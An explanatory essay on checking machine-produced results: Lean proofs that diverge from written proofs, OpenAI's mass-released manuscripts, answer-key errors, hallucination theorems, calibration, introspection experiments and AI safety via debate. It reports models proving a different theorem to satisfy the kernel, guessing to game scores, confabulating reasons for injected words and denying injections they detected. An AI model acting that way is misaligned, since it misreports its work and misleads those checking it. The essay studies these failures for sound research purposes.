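Mathematicians more often check a machine's work with a proof assistant such as Lean. A person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows, regardless of who wrote the proof. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, points out that Lean played a major role in two rival attempts to solve the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid motion can break down.

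Lean cannot check that the formal theorem has the meaning its author intended. Suppose someone states Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but forgets to require that the two numbers be prime. Lean will accept a one-line proof, since any such number is 1 plus the number before it. A reader would notice that mistake at once, but a missing condition in fifty pages of definitions is harder to spot. A formula copied from a textbook may also change meaning, because Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers. In February, members of the Lean community (2026) discussed a passage stating that an expert still has to judge whether a verified proof has the intended meaning.

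OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026 and shared a written proof and a Lean version in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Scientific American reported that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" the proof's correctness. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen replied in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that this guarantee covers the theorem and the Lean proof, but not the written proof.

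A student wants to prove that *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The student writes that *p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and that both factors are at least zero. The factorization is wrong, since at *x* = 0 it gives −1, while *p*(0) is 1. When a user asked GPT-6 Astra to put the argument into Lean, it produced a valid proof based on the correct factorization. Lean accepted that proof, so the theorem is true, but the student's proof is still wrong.

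Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof by comparing the texts by hand. One lemma limits how sharply one function can vary, given limits on another. To control *m* derivatives of the first function, the paper requires *m* + 4 derivatives of the second, but the Lean version requires *m* + 5 and so proves a weaker result. In another place, the Lean code proves a different estimate from the paper's, by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues also show GPT-6 Astra output that supports both findings, but it adds little evidence because their prompts stated what they suspected.

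The mismatches occur because a program that translates a proof into Lean keeps revising its code until the kernel accepts it. If the written proof contains an error, the program can succeed only by proving the theorem some other way.

None of this shows that the Navier–Stokes result is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

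Bastounis and colleagues also claim that faithfully translating every possible text is harder than the halting problem, because a text can be ambiguous in ways that only a hard computation would resolve. For example, "let *n* be the number of steps before this program stops" defines a number only if the program stops. Mathematicians rarely write sentences like that without first showing that the number exists, so translating an ordinary paper may still be possible.

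### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, results that an unreleased model had produced on open problems. The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that they came from giving the model roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI said that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42% and added that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

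OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Zvi points out in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that none of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts.

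Accounts differ on who found the errors. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found them. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Only the first account would be evidence that the company could find its model's mistakes without outside help.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he also complained that OpenAI had not published the problems its model failed to solve.

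Readers could judge the successes better if they could also see the failures. Suppose a model writes a proof for each of 4,000 problems, and 400 of the proofs are right. A reviewer, human or machine, approves 95% of the right proofs and 5% of the wrong ones. The approved proofs then include 380 right ones and 180 wrong ones, so almost a third of them are wrong, even though the reviewer judges 95% of the proofs correctly. Readers therefore need to know how many attempts failed and how the company selected the rest.

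Human checking is slow, and some of the papers are hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and it called one prominent result "a serious hallucination". That verdict is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model wrongly rejects correct proofs.

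Experts can change their minds too. In February, OpenAI ran a model on ten research problems from the First Proof challenge. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI warns that it is hard to tell whether answers to such problems are correct without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company thought at least five attempts were probably right after hearing from experts, but one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong.

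Later in October, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption that certain logic puzzles take exponentially long to solve, and published a Lean proof. Two of the people who proposed the hypothesis joined a group to study the result, and SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that the group said its involvement was not a certification. OpenAI also claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which is part of the basis of particle physics, is mathematically sound. The 1,147-page proof went to a committee of five physicists. The Hindustan Times reports that they wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it, so nobody else can check it until then.

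Mathematicians increasingly need to check work of this kind. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April.

### When the answer key is wrong

A program can mark answers to FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems that Epoch AI uses to test models, because the problems have definite answers, such as a large number. But people wrote the problems and answers. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version, in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, and said the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

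Comparing two numbers is easy, but the result is only as reliable as the answer key. If the key is wrong, a model loses a point for the right answer and gains one for making the same mistake as the author. An error could also be an unclear question, so it doesn't follow that 42% of the answers were false. Strong models can help find such errors, because a question is worth rechecking when several of them disagree with the key in the same way. But they may all have made the same mistake, so somebody still has to work through the problem.

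### Theorems about false answers

A language model usually answers questions without a proof checker or answer key. Several theorems seem to show that, without one, it must sometimes be wrong.

Ziwei Xu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no language model can avoid false answers. They assumed that a program can list all the models in some family, and treated the truth as a function that gives one correct answer to each question. They then used the same kind of argument that shows every sequence predictor fails on some sequence. Suppose the correct answer to the first question differs from the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second differs from the second model's, and so on. Then every model on the list is wrong at least once. With a small change to the argument, every model is wrong infinitely often.

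The argument shows that no model can be right about every conceivable truth, but the truth it constructs has nothing to do with subjects like chemistry or history. A model can also make infinitely many mistakes and still make them very rarely. Suzuki and colleagues (2025) showed that false answers become statistically negligible with enough good training data, a result summarised in Karpowicz's *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025).

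Xu's definition also counts anything other than the correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". If declining doesn't count as a false answer, any model can avoid false answers by declining every question, though it would then be useless.

Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved something closer to practice. They compared writing an answer with the easier-looking task of judging whether a given answer is valid. In their test, half the answers come from the training text, which they assume contains no errors, and half are errors chosen at random. A language model can take this test if we count an answer as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. If |*V*| is the number of valid answers, then

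the model's error rate ≥ 2 × (its failure rate on the test) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures how far the model is from being calibrated. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the answers it classifies as valid and the frequency of those answers in the training text.

In the proof, the model wrongly accepts an error only if it gives that error a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the fraction of errors it accepts can't exceed its probability of writing one of them. It wrongly rejects a valid answer only if it gives that answer a probability of 1/|*E*| or less. If such answers are common in the text, a calibrated model must also put a lot of its total probability on answers at or below that threshold. The valid ones can have a combined probability of at most |*V*|/|*E*|, so the rest goes to errors. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

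Suppose the question is the birthday of someone whom the training text never mentions. One date is right and the other 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the 1/364 cutoff for calling a date valid, so it calls every date invalid. That is wrong for the half of the test where the date is valid and right for the other half. The bound implies that the model will write a wrong date at least 1 − 1/364 of the time, or 99.7%, which is about the error rate of a random guess.

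A model that answers "I don't know" makes no such error, which is consistent with the theorem. The training text seldom contains that reply, so δ is close to 1 for such a model and the bound is uninformative. The result therefore applies to a model that closely imitates its training text. Developers can later train that model to decline to answer.

Kalai and colleagues think developers often fail to do this because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. They suggest telling the model a threshold *t*, giving one point for a right answer and taking away *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong one. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer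 loses three points, and a model that is only 60% sure should decline.

Karpowicz's theorem is about how a model combines what its parts know. He imagines components of the network competing to influence the answer. When a question makes them compete over a fact that they all hold, he proves, no way of combining them can satisfy four conditions at once:

- it reports what they know truthfully
- it adds no confidence beyond what they supplied
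- every relevant component stays willing to contribute
- the answer is the best that the available knowledge allows

The theorem depends on this model of a network and on a particular way of accounting for confidence. Karpowicz says the theorem does not show that any answer is false, since an overconfident answer can still be right by luck.

Extra confidence is sometimes justified. Suppose a car was as likely as not to be red, and two independent witnesses, each 80% reliable, both say that it was. You should then be about 94% sure, which is more confidence than either witness alone would justify. Whether a network's extra confidence is justified depends on how independent its components are, which the theorem doesn't specify.

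In Karpowicz's example, a model has information that one country wanted a trade agreement from talks with another, but none about what happened. It could invent a deal, decline to answer, or answer that the countries were discussing trade but that it doesn't have information about the outcome. He counts the last as a compromise because users may find it irritating, though most people would call it the right answer.

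### Whether models know when to decline

To decline to answer at the right moments, a model needs some sense of when it is likely to be wrong. A reasoner is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that nothing inside a language model separates true continuations from false ones. If that were so, the model's confidence should carry no information about whether its answers were right.

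In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic asked large models to answer questions and then to give the probability that their own answers were true. On multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, the models were well calibrated, meaning that their confidence closely matched their accuracy. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy on one test rose from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points after developers trained it on human ratings.

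Newer models differ mainly in how often they decline. In 2025 OpenAI compared two of them on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model avoided most of the wrong answers by declining to answer, and lost very few right ones, so it could partly distinguish between the two. When it did answer, it was still wrong more than half the time.

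Training models to reason may make them worse at declining questions they cannot answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions that have no known answer, rest on a false assumption or leave out essential information. Reasoning training made models 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer. This is perhaps unsurprising, since developers usually reward such models for right answers to problems that have one.

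Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2024) put the same question to a model several times and grouped the answers by meaning, instead of asking the model how sure it was. If ten attempts at a person's birthday give ten different dates, the model is probably inventing them, but if all ten agree, the answer is more likely to be right. The method cannot catch a mistake the model repeats every time, for example because the mistake was in its training text.

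A model can also be calibrated without knowing which of its answers are right. If a calibrated model gives 100 answers with 70% confidence, about 30 will be wrong, and it can't identify which ones. Under the working definition of knowledge, a calibrated model that answers only when it is 99% sure knows most of what it says. But researchers can measure calibration only on questions whose answers they already have, and must assume that it carries over to the rest.

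### Whether models can observe themselves

People also seem to learn about their own minds by noticing what they are thinking. In *Looking Inward*, Felix Binder and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can do something similar. They trained one model to predict facts about its own answers, such as whether the second letter of its reply to a certain prompt would be a vowel. They trained a second model to predict the first one's answers from many examples of its behaviour. If the first model knew only what an observer could learn about it, the second should have predicted its answers equally well.

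Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o, a generally stronger model that had been trained on Llama's behaviour. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with more training, its predictions changed to match. The advantage of self-prediction disappeared on harder tasks, such as predicting features of a long story.

A model's ability to predict its own answers may be less like introspection than it seems. To predict the second letter of its answer, a model could work out the answer and look at the letter. It would have an advantage over other models because it runs the same network that produces the answer, much as you can find out what you would say by saying it under your breath.

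Siyuan Song and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that language models have privileged access to the probabilities they give to sentences. They asked 21 open models which of two sentences was more grammatical, and compared the answers with those probabilities. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic ran a more direct test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the pattern of activity that a word such as "bread" produced in a Claude model, then added that pattern back while the model was doing something unrelated and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported one and named the right concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. It also reported the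 injected thought before writing anything about the concept, so it wasn't inferring the thought from its own words.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. When he also injected the word's pattern into the model's earlier activity, it more often answered that it had meant to write the word, and made up a reason. Its answers therefore drew on its earlier activity, but changing that activity could make them wrong about what it had intended.

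Ely Hahami and colleagues (2025) repeated the injection test on a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also found a 20% success rate. The success rate fell sharply when they rephrased the question or offered a choice of concepts. But the model could judge how strong an injection was with up to 70% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. This suggests that the model detected a disturbance but had little access to its content.

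Two follow-ups from 2026 suggest that models detect more than they report. Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights almost always denied that a concept had been injected, although its internal layers carried a clear signal of the injection. After they gave it accurate information about how a model might introspect, its detection rate rose from under 1% to nearly 40%, with few extra false alarms. Uzay Macar and colleagues traced the ability to detect injected concepts to the training that follows text prediction, and increased detection by removing a pattern in the network associated with refusing requests.

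In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer because they had injected the concept or recorded the behaviour. The experiments also concern what a model can tell about its own states, not whether its beliefs are true. A model with perfect introspection could correctly report that it was sure of a date when the date was wrong.

### Claims that nobody knows how to check

A theory of consciousness has no proof checker, but experiments can test parts of it. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a research group, published a comparison of two leading theories, using predictions that supporters of both had agreed on beforehand. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another as a whole. The group recorded brain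 activity in 256 people as they looked at images, and some of each theory's predictions did not match the results.

Experiments like this depend on people saying or otherwise showing what they experience. Adrien Doerig and colleagues (2019) pointed out that for any network whose signals loop back, there is another whose signals travel only forwards and which gives the same outputs for the same inputs over a fixed period. Integrated information theory implies that the first may be conscious and the second cannot be, yet both would give the same reports. Researchers could inspect the networks to see which one had loops, but that would not tell them which one was conscious.

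Suppose a machine states the true theory of consciousness. Under the working definition, it knows the theory if it used a reliable process to reach it, even if it cannot show that the process is reliable. To be entitled to say that it knows, it would also need some evidence that the process is reliable on questions of this kind.

A reasoner's success in other areas might give us some evidence that its answers are right where we can't check them. When Galileo reported mountains on the Moon, people could test his telescope on distant buildings and then walk over to check. One critic, Martin Horky, agreed that it worked on Earth but said that it deceived in the heavens. Horky was wrong, and there was good reason to think so even then, because the telescope affected light the same way wherever the light came from. We would need a similar reason to think that a machine that had been right about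 mathematics would also be right about consciousness, and it is hard to think of one. If a model became good at mathematics because a program rewarded its correct proofs, it had a source of correction that nobody can supply for consciousness.

Agreement among several machines would support the theory only if they had reached it independently, which is doubtful for models that learned from the same human writing. The machine's own experience, if it has any, would give it evidence that we lack. But its reports of that experience would be hard to use, because people taught it how to talk about experience, and its reports about much simpler states are still unreliable.

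Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that two machines argue in front of a human judge. Each attacks the weakest step in the other's case, until their disagreement is small enough for the judge to check. The method borrows the idea behind interactive proofs, and it might work well for a long calculation. In a debate about consciousness, the last disagreement could be whether a simple circuit feels anything, which the judge has no way to check.

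We could still confirm much of the machine's theory ourselves. If it predicted better than any rival what patients under anaesthetic would later remember, or which brain injuries would end awareness, we would have ordinary scientific evidence that it identifies the right brain activity. That evidence would not show that the theory explains why the activity comes with experience. To judge the explanation, we would have to assess the machine's argument, and we could not follow it if McGinn is right about the concepts available to us.
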